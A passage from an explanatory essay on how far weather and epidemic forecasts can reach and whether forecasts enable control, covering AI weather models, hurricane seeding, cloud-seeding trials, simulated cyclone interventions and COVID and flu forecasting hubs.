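where p describes how steeply the energy of motion falls from large eddies to small ones. Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, give p as 3 for large weather systems and 5/3 for smaller ones. When p is 5/3, each halving of size cuts the time to 63% of what it was. When p is 3, the time is the same at every size.

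Suppose errors in 500 km eddies take four days to spoil the forecast of a 1,000 km storm system. The table shows how long the forecast lasts as measurement improves, assuming p is the same at all sizes.

| Largest eddies the forecaster gets wrong | Forecast lasts, if p = 5/3 | Forecast lasts, if p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 4.0 days | 4 days |
| 250 km | 6.5 days | 8 days |
| About 60 km | 9.1 days | 16 days |
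| About 1 km | 10.7 days | 40 days |
| None, however small | 10.8 days | No limit |

When p is 5/3, the steps form a shrinking series (4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 1.0 + …) whose sum never exceeds 10.8 days. Measuring every eddy down to 1 km instead of 60 km would be a major achievement, but it would add only about a day and a half.

The usual two-week estimate for the real atmosphere is slightly older than this argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later, more realistic simulations put the limit at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Hakim and colleagues quote an estimate that the limit is about five days beyond the range of ECMWF's physics model, and that forecasters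 would need 40 to 50 years to reach it at the recent rate of progress. The AI models may shorten that time.

The limit applies to detailed forecasts, such as where a storm will be on a particular day. Averages can be predictable much further ahead, especially where the slowly changing ocean influences them. NOAA forecast the very strong El Niño of 2026 months in advance. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world.

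### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather in six-hour steps. They ran a forecast from a date in 2020 and compared it with a detailed reconstruction of the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the later error, then change all the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeated this a hundred times to fit the first two days of weather, then moved on to five days, eight, and eventually 14.

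They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year. At ten days, the squared error fell by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. An 86% fall makes the typical error about 63% smaller. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts were at five. They remained useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33. Yet the changes to the starting state were only about as large as the errors forecasting centres typically make in estimating it.

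Nobody could have issued these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right changes required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Similarly, a pinball player with a film of a finished game could search a simulator for the launch that best reproduces the ball's path. She might match many bounces, but she couldn't do this before the ball was launched, because she would need the film.

Other results in the paper suggest how hard it would be to achieve this improvement without hindsight. Adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each day. The changes also had to be extremely fine. With numbers that hold about seven significant digits, the fitting stopped helping after about two weeks, and Vonich and Hakim had to use more precise numbers to go further. No weather instrument is accurate to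 seven digits. When they started GraphCast from two nearly identical states, the difference between the forecasts doubled about once a day, so a tiny mistake in the starting state would soon matter.

Vonich and Hakim then tried the adjusted starting states in another AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days the squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some of the forecasts got worse. If the changes had only corrected mistakes about the atmosphere, they should have helped both models by similar amounts. Much of GraphCast's gain therefore probably came from cancelling the model's errors. The comparison is slightly biased against Pangu-Weather, which could use only about half of the adjusted data. But its improvement, though smaller, suggests that some of the changes did correct mistakes about the atmosphere.

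A deeper objection is that AI models may leave out the process that limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, made tiny changes to the starting state of an AI model. In physics models, such changes grow very fast at first, as Lorenz's argument requires. They didn't in the AI model, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the weather is predictable without limit. When the starting errors were as large as those in today's forecasts, the AI model mostly agreed with the physics models. It could therefore make good forecasts now and still be unreliable for estimating how far ahead forecasts could ever reach.

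Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model. They think this means small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems. A match by luck is also unlikely, because the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce.

However, fitting to a known outcome can also hide the effect of small eddies. Suppose a cluster of thunderstorms, too small for GraphCast's grid of roughly 100 km, shifts the jet stream on the fifth day. The fitting procedure could reproduce the shift by changing the large-scale winds on the first day. The forecast would then follow the real weather, even though no measurement on the first day could have revealed the shift. The experiment therefore shows that GraphCast can reproduce a month of real weather from a suitable start, but not that anyone,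 including a superintelligence, could find that start in time.

### What the forecasts are worth

Forecasters have cut the errors in predicted hurricane positions by three quarters, but they still cannot steer a hurricane. Nearly all the measured benefits are protective. There are exceptions, such as reservoir operators who use rain forecasts to decide when to release water, but most users can only prepare for the weather.

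Preparation can still be worth a lot. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. They compared counties that had similar wind and rain but forecast errors of different sizes. These errors would not affect the damage if nobody acted on forecasts or if preparing did no good.

Molina and Rudik calculated that improvements in forecasts since 2007 had reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The saving per storm is more than the United States spent on all federal weather forecasting in 2015. When the forecast wind speed was 10 metres per second too low, damage in a county rose by $220 million, or more than $5,500 per person. Forecasts also affected federal spending before a storm. Counties that expected hurricane-force winds received $36 million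 more for protective measures, such as police overtime for evacuations, than those that expected weaker winds.

Ordinary temperature forecasts save lives too. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, matched all recorded deaths in the mainland United States from 2005 to 2017 with the local temperature and the previous day's forecast. Deaths rose when the forecast had been too mild, but didn't fall when it had been too extreme. So if forecasts are two degrees too low on one hot day and two degrees too high on another, more people die than if both had been accurate, even though the average error is zero.

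From this pattern, they estimated that halving the typical error would save 2,200 lives a year. After allowing for the cost of acting on forecasts, they valued the improvement at $2.1 billion a year, only about a tenth of the value they put on the lives saved. Electricity use and people's daily schedules also changed with the forecast, so some of the benefit depends on having an air conditioner or a job that lets people stay out of the sun.

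### Warnings and shelters

Cyclone deaths have fallen enormously in Bangladesh, but the effect of forecasts there is harder to separate from that of other kinds of protection. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, put the toll at 500,000 in the 1970 cyclone and 4,234 in Cyclone Sidr in 2007. Over those decades the country improved its warnings, but it also built shelters and embankments, planted trees along the coast and organised evacuations.

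The storms also differed. In *Why relatively fewer people died?* (2009), Bimal Kanti Paul attributed much of Sidr's lower toll to timely warnings and evacuation, but some of it to where the storm came ashore and its physical characteristics. The hundredfold fall therefore doesn't measure what forecasts alone achieved.

The 1991 Bangladesh cyclone, which killed about 138,000 people, provides better evidence of how well shelters protect people. Bern, Sniezek and colleagues (1993), in *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, surveyed 1,123 people from affected communities. Nearly 22% of those who had not reached a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who had reached one survived. The sample wasn't random, and people who reached a strong building may have been fitter or lived closer to it, but the difference is very large.

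In a village of 1,000 people with the same death rates, about 220 die if nobody gets a warning and everyone stays at home. A warning saves nobody if there is no strong building and no way to leave. It saves about 110 people if there is a shelter for 500, and all 220 if there is room for everyone. Because the forecast's value depends on the shelter available, it makes little sense to credit the forecast with one percentage of the lives saved and the shelter with another. Roads matter in the same way when people have to evacuate.

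Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar. Indian forecasters said they had warned Myanmar's authorities two days before it struck. The comparison with Bangladesh is rough, because Nargis crossed a low, crowded delta that rarely has such storms. But giving the authorities two days' notice was not enough to protect people who had nowhere safe to go, many of whom never received a useful warning.

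In rich countries, too, forecasts are only one form of protection. Molina and Rudik compared their result with another economist's estimate of the climate-related losses the United States would avoid by making the best long-term investments in protection against hurricanes. The savings from better forecasts since 2007 were about half as large.

### Telling farmers when the rain will come

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a forecast from the effects of wealth and roads, because the groups are similar in both. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in 250 Indian villages, where farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. The researchers gave some villages a long-range forecast of its arrival, gave others insurance against a late monsoon, and gave the rest neither.

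The effect of the forecast depended on what farmers had expected. Those who learned that the rain would come later than they thought planted substantially less land, while those who got good news spent more on their crops. Farmers with the forecast also changed which crops they grew. Insurance led farmers to invest more but didn't change their choice of crops, since it gave them no information about the season ahead.

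AI has made such forecasts much easier to produce and distribute. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined output from Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AI model, and correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall for a time on its way north. The number of farmers reached doesn't show how much they gained, and the trial is better evidence of that.

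## Has anyone learned to change the weather?

The scientists who made the first computer forecasts hoped to control the weather as well as predict it. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose Princeton group produced those forecasts in 1950, wrote in 1955 that people would probably intervene in the weather and climate within a few decades. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who heard von Neumann lecture on the idea, later described the plan. Computers would predict the stable parts of the weather and find the places in the unstable parts where a small push could tip the weather one way or the other.

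Researchers at General Electric seemed to have found a way to change the weather. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer made a cloud snow by dropping dry ice into it from an aircraft, and Bernard Vonnegut found that silver iodide worked too. Their colleague Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, made much bigger claims. In October 1947 a hurricane turned and struck Georgia soon after an aircraft had dropped dry ice into it. Langmuir attributed the turn to the dry ice, although the storm had probably begun to turn beforehand.

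Photographs of clear lanes through the clouds persuaded many people at the time. However, *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation* (Geerts and Rauber, 2022) points out that an aircraft can make such lanes without dry ice. The low pressure behind its propeller tips can freeze droplets, and the air it pushes down can clear the cloud.

### Project Stormfury

From 1962 to 1983 the US government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of tall thunderstorms around the calm eye. Air spiralling inwards speeds up as it nears the centre. The seeding was meant to form a new ring of thunderstorms farther out, which would intercept this air. The old ring would then die and the strongest winds would slow. In the simplest version of the theory, wind speed is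 inversely proportional to the ring's radius, so widening the ring from 20 km to 25 km would cut the wind speed by a fifth.

To start the outer ring, aircraft would drop silver iodide into clouds just outside the eyewall. Clouds often contain supercooled water, which is still liquid below 0°C, and silver iodide makes it freeze. Freezing releases heat, which should make the clouds grow. According to NOAA, even a 10% reduction in wind would have been worthwhile, because destructive power rises steeply with wind speed.

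To qualify for seeding, a hurricane had to be intense, have a well-formed eye, be within range of the aircraft and have less than a 10% chance of reaching land within a day, according to the National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction*. The scientists seeded only four: Esther (1961, just before the project formally began), Beulah (1963), Debbie (1969) and Ginger (1971). The winds fell by 10–30% on four of the eight days they seeded. For the other four days, they blamed faulty seeding or a poor choice of storm, which made their theory hard to refute.

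Debbie gave the most encouraging results. Navy jets seeded it every two hours from 9 am to 3 pm on 18 August, and its peak winds fell from 98 knots to 68. Nobody seeded it the next day, and by the 20th its winds were back up to 99 knots, then fell to 84 after another round of seeding. But NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding* records that Debbie formed a second eyewall on the 19th, before the second round.

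In the late 1970s the researchers began studying unseeded hurricanes. Hugh Willoughby and three colleagues published the conclusions in 1985, and NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarises them. Hurricanes contained plenty of natural ice and little supercooled water, so silver iodide had hardly anything to freeze. Intense hurricanes also often replaced their eyewalls without seeding. A new eyewall formed outside the old one, the old one faded and the winds dropped, the same changes the Stormfury scientists had expected seeding to cause.

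Suppose, for illustration, that a strong hurricane has an even chance of weakening by at least 10% on any given day. Even if seeding did nothing, we would then expect four successes in eight days.

Helmut Weickmann, a NOAA scientist, had raised similar doubts before the project ended. In *Project STORMFURY* (1978), he noted that nobody had measured conditions above the freezing level in the hurricanes seeded between 1961 and 1969. He also cited a calculation that seeding could add at most as much energy as the clouds released naturally in 31 seconds.

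Accurate forecasts of each storm's strength would have exposed the problem sooner and saved the researchers some of the 20 years they spent on silver iodide, but they would not have made it work.

### How cloud seeding works

Seeding is more plausible in winter clouds over mountains. Wind blowing up a slope cools, and its moisture condenses into droplets. Above about −40°C, a droplet freezes only if it touches ice or a particle with a similar crystal structure, and such particles are scarce. Silver iodide supplies more of them. Once some ice has formed, vapour condenses more readily onto it than onto liquid water, so the droplets evaporate and their vapour freezes onto the ice crystals, which become heavy enough to fall as snow.

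Operators release silver iodide from aircraft or from generators on the ground. In warmer clouds they can instead use salt particles, which absorb water and grow into large drops that collect smaller ones.

All of these methods need a suitable cloud, so they work least well in a drought, when people most want them. Aiming is also difficult. According to Geerts and Rauber, weather radar can't detect the tiny supercooled droplets, and the amount of supercooled water is among the hardest things for a weather model to predict. Ground crews therefore usually release silver iodide throughout a storm and hope that it reaches the right parts of the cloud. A better forecast would directly help them seed more effectively.

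### What the trials found

Researchers ran many randomised trials between the 1960s and the 1980s. Some reported large effects, but later reviewers found serious faults, such as selective use of data and comparison areas chosen after the results were known. The trials were also too short to detect the effect researchers were looking for.

Israel based a national programme on two of the early trials, the second of which ended in 1976. Both had found large, statistically significant increases in rain. After 38 years of routine seeding in the north, researchers tested seeding again in a randomised trial that ran from 2013 to 2020 (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023, *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment*). They used forecasts of how much rain would fall on the target area to reduce the effect of natural variation.

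Seeding increased rain by an estimated 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from −11% to 16%. The researchers stopped the experiment a year early because the result was disappointing, and the Israel Water Authority ended routine seeding. Even after seven years, and with forecasts used to make the comparison more precise, the interval was too wide to rule out a useful increase of 10% or a decrease of the same size.

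A trial in Wyoming had a similar problem. Its designers expected seeding to increase snow by 15–20% in the storms they treated, and calculated they would need 100 to 150 cases to detect that. They collected 118 in six years, but the effect appeared to be much smaller than expected, and detecting it would have taken more than 1,000 cases, or more than 50 years at the same pace. A trial in Australia's Snowy Mountains, with 107 cases over five winters, also measured an increase too small to be statistically significant.

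Scientists have since looked for the effect inside the cloud. In the 2017 SNOWIE experiment in Idaho, they released silver iodide from an aircraft and watched with radar. In three cases where hardly any snow was falling naturally, lines of snow appeared downwind of the aircraft's path. This was much better evidence that seeding caused the snow than a comparison of average snowfall. But 15 of the 18 seeding flights gave less clear results, often because natural snow could have hidden the effect.

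In each of the three clear cases, 20 to 24 minutes of seeding produced between 120,000 and 340,000 cubic metres of water. At 300 litres per person per day, the largest amount would supply about 3,100 people for a year. That may well justify the cost of a flight, but these cases don't show how much water seeding adds over a winter.

Operators often say seeding adds 5–15%. Geerts and Rauber object that it is rarely clear whether such figures refer to one storm, all treated storms or the whole season. If seeding adds 10% to the snow from treated storms, and those storms bring 40% of the winter's snow, the winter total rises by only 4%.

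The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed studies of cloud seeding in *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024). Their estimates of the additional rain or snow ranged from 0 to 20%. Governments fund seeding despite this uncertainty. State and local agencies in nine US states spent or planned to spend at least $20 million on it in 2024, according to GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026), and China spent more than $1.34 billion on weather modification between 2012 and 2017. This spending may be rational, since a small increase in water can be valuable in a dry region, but it is weak evidence that seeding works.

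### Rainmaker's claims

Rainmaker, an American company founded in 2023, seeds clouds with drones, which can fly into icy conditions without endangering a crew. It has built its own radars and weather models. The company says in National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026) that it can prove it made snow in January 2026. It says it then produced 143 million gallons of water in operations early that year, and another 19 million gallons in three hours in Alaska in August.

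| Seeding | Water (cubic metres) | People supplied for a year |
|---|---|---|
| SNOWIE, smallest clear case | 120,000 | 1,100 |
| SNOWIE, largest clear case | 340,000 | 3,100 |
| Rainmaker, three hours in Alaska (company's figure) | 72,000 | 660 |
| Rainmaker, early 2026 (company's figure) | 540,000 | 4,900 |

Katja Friedrich, one of the SNOWIE scientists, sees promise in the drones but is sceptical of Rainmaker's numbers. She worries that companies are overselling seeding because the American West is short of water. She says of her own experiment that "really the amount is not as much as we hoped for".

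Even if Rainmaker's figures are right, its operations early in the year produced only about 1.6 times as much water as SNOWIE's best 24 minutes. The company could produce more by flying more drones and choosing clouds better, but it would still depend on suitable clouds. Derek Blestrud, an atmospheric scientist at Idaho Power, says, "We can only nudge mother nature." The utility seeds clouds to fill its hydroelectric reservoirs and reports an average increase of about 10%.

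### The energy in a storm

An average hurricane drops about 21 billion cubic metres of rain a day. SNOWIE's best run produced as much water as such a storm drops in 1.4 seconds.

Landsea's *How much energy does a hurricane release?* calculates that condensing that much rain releases heat at a rate of about 6 × 10^14 watts. Only about one part in 400 of this goes into keeping up the winds. Goldenberg and Willoughby's *Why don't we try to destroy tropical cyclones by nuking them?* gives a lower estimate for the heat, 5 to 20 × 10^13 watts, but even this is 5 to 20 times humanity's rate of energy use in 1990. It is roughly the heat of a ten-megaton nuclear bomb exploding every 20 minutes.

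A bomb wouldn't help much anyway, because its shock wave would pass through the storm and leave the air pressure as it was. Weakening a hurricane from Category 5, the strongest, to Category 2 would take about half a tonne of extra air over every square metre of the eye. For an eye with a radius of 20 km, that is more than half a billion tonnes.

Attacking storms while they are young would take less energy. About 80 tropical disturbances form in the Atlantic each year, and only about five become hurricanes. A perfect forecaster could treat just those five instead of all 80, which would cut the work sixteenfold. But if each disturbance had even a tenth of a hurricane's power, it would still be far too strong to stop by brute force. Landsea makes the same objection in *Why don't we try to destroy tropical cyclones* to a long list of proposals, including icebergs, carbon black and giant fans.

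People may have much more control over the planet's average temperature than over its weather. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the Earth by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and some researchers propose doing the same deliberately. The change in the planet's energy would come from the sunlight that the particles reflect. Such a scheme might cool the world without letting anyone choose the weather in a particular city on a particular day.

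### Using chaos as an amplifier

The energy comparison assumes that a controller has to overpower the storm. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman revived von Neumann's hope that this might be unnecessary. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small, carefully chosen changes can grow into large ones using the atmosphere's own energy.

If the effect of a push doubles every day, a push made ten days early can be about a thousand times weaker than one made on the day and still have the same effect. But the controller needs to know ten days ahead which way to push, and waiting for a more reliable forecast means pushing harder.

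Many early studies avoided this problem by giving the controller a perfect forecast. They simulated a storm without an intervention, then simulated it again with one, as if the controller could have known the first run in advance. Miyoshi and Sun's controller for Lorenz's butterfly worked without a perfect forecast, but that system has only three variables.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* applies this approach to a much more realistic storm, simulated in an area 2,000 km across. Yohei Sawada and colleagues used one simulation as the "real" cyclone and 100 others to estimate its state. Every hour for three days, the controller took measurements, forecast one hour ahead, calculated where drying the air near the sea surface would weaken the storm most, and removed moisture there.

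The controller tried to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 hectopascals (hPa) to 960, because higher central pressure generally means a weaker cyclone. Five of the six settings eventually raised the pressure by similar amounts, and the maximum winds fell substantially. The target increase of 5 hPa was modest, only about a tenth of what Goldenberg and Willoughby's half-tonne of air per square metre would produce.

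The most effective places to dry the air were about 250 km from the cyclone's centre. Drying the air there reduced the moisture reaching the thunderstorms of the eyewall, so they released less heat and the winds weakened. The controller found these places from the differences between its 100 simulations, without being given an explanation of how cyclones work.

At its least selective setting, the controller dried nearly all the air near the surface around the storm. At stricter settings it treated only the places where the calculated benefit stood out most clearly from the uncertainty, and it could work with patches smaller than 1,000 square km at a time. An earlier study of cooling the ocean found that weakening a cyclone would require treating around 100,000 square km. The two methods are too different for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that good calculation could greatly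 reduce the size of the intervention, which supports those who expect a lot from superintelligence.

The method failed to raise the pressure at its strictest setting, which allowed drying only at points that scored at least 95% as high as the best one. A threshold of 92.5% had worked. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment enough times to estimate how often the method would succeed.

Even the small patches need a very large intervention. The controller removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square km, that comes to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water, a little less than SNOWIE's best run produced as snow. Removing this much vapour corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. Thin chemical films on water can cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows whether they would hold together in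 a cyclone's waves or how they would affect marine life. The operation would also have to move as the storm developed.

The controller's measurements were close to ideal too. Every hour, it received wind, temperature and humidity readings at many heights and every 10 km across the storm, with wind accurate to about 0.1 metres per second. It also used the same model that simulated the "real" cyclone, so its theory of how storms work contained no mistakes. A superintelligence could perhaps build a better model, but it would still need the instruments and the means to dry the air.

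### Moving the rain

Researchers have also simulated interventions to reduce heavy rain. Japan's Moonshot programme funds much of this work and aims to find ways of weakening extreme rainfall by 2050. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design*, Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025) first simulated a small, idealised cloud, where changing the wind in one grid cell could reduce rain. When they simulated the weather around Japan on a day in July 2007, changing the wind in a single cell, 20 km across, had a negligible effect. They had to change it over about 10,000 square km to reduce rain usefully, and they call carrying out such an intervention a major challenge.

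In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) took 219 cases of extreme rain from 2022 and used GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to search for changes in wind and temperature that would reduce the rain in the next 12-hour forecast. Each search took about eight seconds. The weakest changes cut the forecast rain in the target area by 31% on average and the strongest by 85%. In the cases they examined closely, rain increased in neighbouring areas, so an intervention that protected one town might flood another.

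They also tested a method designed to fool AI weather models. It cut the rain by 95%, but in some cases the rain vanished without any increase nearby, so the method had probably exploited a flaw in GenCast rather than found a way to stop rain. Ueyama and colleagues' own changes were more believable, and some also worked in GraphCast. They reduced the rain in examples from India and Brazil, but were only partly successful in one from Japan. Nobody has yet checked them in a physics-based model. Whenever a plan is made with an imperfect model, a powerful search can find the model's mistakes as easily as plans that would really work. A superintelligence would need to test its plans on real weather to know which it had found.

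Ueyama and colleagues left humidity alone because, they argue, the sea replaces moisture too quickly for anyone to reduce it in time. If they are right, drying the air around a cyclone won't work unless the controller can also stop the sea from evaporating.

### How long regional control could last

Nobody could adjust the whole atmosphere, so a practical controller would act only in the region it cared about. Weather from outside would keep blowing in. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimates how long the controller could keep such a region close to a chosen course:

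T ≈ (1/λ) × ln[(γ + λ) × E_in / (b × E_out)]

Here E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the actual and desired weather inside and outside the region. The difference outside grows at rate λ, the controller shrinks the difference inside at rate γ, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside.

The controller's strength, γ, is inside the logarithm, just as measurement accuracy is in the formula for the predictability horizon. If γ is already much larger than λ, doubling it extends control by only one doubling time of the errors outside. If those errors double every day, making the controller eight times as strong extends control by three days.

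Sawada tested the idea on a simple chaotic equation with 100 different starting states. Controls spread over the whole area could keep the system on its intended path if they were strong and dense enough. The same controls confined to one small region worked only briefly before errors spread in from outside that region.

Careful planning can add some time. Under the formula, the controller has longer when the target differs from the natural weather only inside the region, and when the surroundings barely affect the storm, as with an isolated thunderstorm. When one target becomes unreachable, the controller can choose another. Sawada's cyclone controller in effect did this every hour by recalculating its target from its latest forecasts.

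## Have better epidemic forecasts helped to stop epidemics?

A good epidemic forecast could achieve more than a good storm forecast, because people can't steer a hurricane but can slow an epidemic with vaccines, antiviral drugs, isolation of the sick and school closures. Lauren Ancel Meyers leads a new flu forecasting centre at the University of Texas at Austin, with funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). She told Yarbrough (2026, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*) that "unlike the weather, we can actually change the course of an epidemic". But epidemics are harder to forecast than storms, because people react to news of an outbreak.

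### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. New infections multiply by R with each generation of cases, so after n generations

new infections = starting infections × R^n

An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. R0 is the value when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. To bring R below 1, people must prevent more than this share of the infections that would otherwise happen:

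1 − 1/R0

If R0 is 2.5, preventing 60% of transmission stops an epidemic from growing. Health officials can do this with vaccines, isolation or closures, and they don't need to know how large the epidemic would otherwise have become.

A forecaster needs to know R precisely, especially when it is close to 1. Suppose a city has 1,000 new infections per generation, a generation lasts five days, and R is somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. After 30 days the city will have about 530 new infections per generation if R is 0.9 and about 1,770 if it is 1.1, so the forecaster can't say whether infections will rise or fall. If R were between 2.4 and 2.6, she would at least know that they would rise steeply.

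### Why forecasts fail at turning points

New infections peak when R falls to 1. R falls as people become immune, take precautions or obey restrictions, but these effects barely show in data from the early rise, so models that make very different assumptions about them can fit that data equally well but predict very different peaks.

Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found this problem in Spain's first wave of COVID-19. When they fitted a model to data from before the peak, it gave only a 26% probability that the epidemic would peak at all. Spain tightened its restrictions on 30 March, and the epidemic peaked around 18 April. Even with data from after the peak, the date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months. Castro and colleagues nevertheless thought the forecast justified the tighter restrictions. A government can judge that waiting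 for the peak is too risky without knowing when the peak will come.

An epidemic's turning points can be hard to spot even after they have happened. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* analyzes the 2003 Toronto outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease. Its method could not have detected the three main turning points until five to ten days after they occurred.

Chance adds another limit. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, studied outbreaks in which R is already below 1 and the forecaster knows it exactly. In the simplest case, an outbreak that starts with one person has an average final size of 1/(1 − R), and the standard deviation divided by that average is

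√[R(1 + R) / (1 − R)]

If R is 0.8, the average outbreak has five cases, but the standard deviation is about 13. Most outbreaks end almost at once and a few become large, depending on whom the first patients happen to meet. The standard deviation is smaller than the average only when R is below about 0.41. Strong control therefore makes outbreaks easier to forecast, whether or not forecasts helped to achieve that control.

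Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, were more optimistic. They measured how irregular disease records are from the order of successive values. Three weekly counts, for example, can rank in six different orders, and if all six are equally common, the order contains no pattern a forecaster can use. They found a fundamental limit on how far ahead disease can be forecast, but this limit was often longer than a single outbreak, so they expected forecasts within an outbreak to succeed.

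*Predictability limit of partially observed systems* applies the same measure to eight diseases in US states, including flu, measles and whooping cough, and finds that they become less predictable as the share of infections recorded falls. More testing could therefore improve forecasts in ways that better analysis of the same data could not.

### Flu searches and COVID forecasts

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated current flu levels from Google searches. Official figures took a week or two to arrive, so reliable estimates would have given hospitals more time to prepare. Google's engineers tested 50 million search terms and kept the 45 that best matched past flu figures. With so many candidates, some were likely to match by coincidence.

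*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the official figure. Projecting forward from official data that were a few weeks old was more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

During the pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly predictions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into a single "ensemble" forecast. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models that predicted deaths. Two thirds beat a naive baseline, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as at one week. Deaths are relatively easy to forecast a few weeks ahead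 because most of the people who will die by then have already caught the disease.

Cases give an earlier warning but are harder to predict. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most of the forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead, beat the baseline, but they failed when people most needed them, as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. In those periods, ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

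Flu forecasts have the same weakness. The CDC has run a forecasting contest, FluSight, nearly every winter since 2013. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. In the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 12 of 39 models met a harder test, beating the baseline in every jurisdiction. The CDC's ensemble was one of the 12 and ranked seventh overall, but it missed both the surge in late December and the fall in mid-January.

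Forecasts for Germany in 2024–25 were good on average, but many models predicted that severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, about two or three weeks before they did (Schienle and colleagues 2026, *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany*).

### What AI forecasts have added

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes a Google system that uses a language model to write forecasting programs, tests them and keeps improving the best ones. When forecasting COVID hospital admissions in 2024–25, the system had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC-backed ensemble.

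However, the test used past data that officials had since corrected. Hospitals often report late, and the human teams had made their forecasts from the incomplete figures available at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026) showed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that this difference in data explained virtually all of Google's 11% advantage. The system beat the ensemble by 31% where the latest figure later changed by more than a quarter, but did no better where it hardly changed. The false advantage suggests how much forecasters could gain from having accurate figures sooner.

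A revised version then competed in real time in 2025–26 and topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it forecast. *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reports that this version came first in the CDC's flu evaluation. AI has therefore improved epidemic forecasting, although much of its apparent early advantage was not real.

Other systems have mostly had easier tests. PandemicLLM (2025) uses a language model to predict whether hospital admissions will rise or fall from text about variants, policies and recent cases. It beat existing models in a test on 19 months of past COVID data from all 50 US states. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for early signs of outbreaks. In one historical case, the agent predicted a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official alert. Tests on past data can overstate how well such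 systems would work during an outbreak, as Google's did.

There is much less evidence that these improvements have changed decisions. In October 2026 the CDC launched a website that it says can identify a state's flu peak two to three weeks earlier than previous methods (WSB-TV 2026, *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever*). Hospitals could use the extra time to arrange staff, and officials could move tests and drugs to where they expect a surge. Nobody has yet shown how often they do this or how many lives it saves. There is much better evidence for hurricane forecasts, because economists have measured what people did with them.

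### Projections that prompt action

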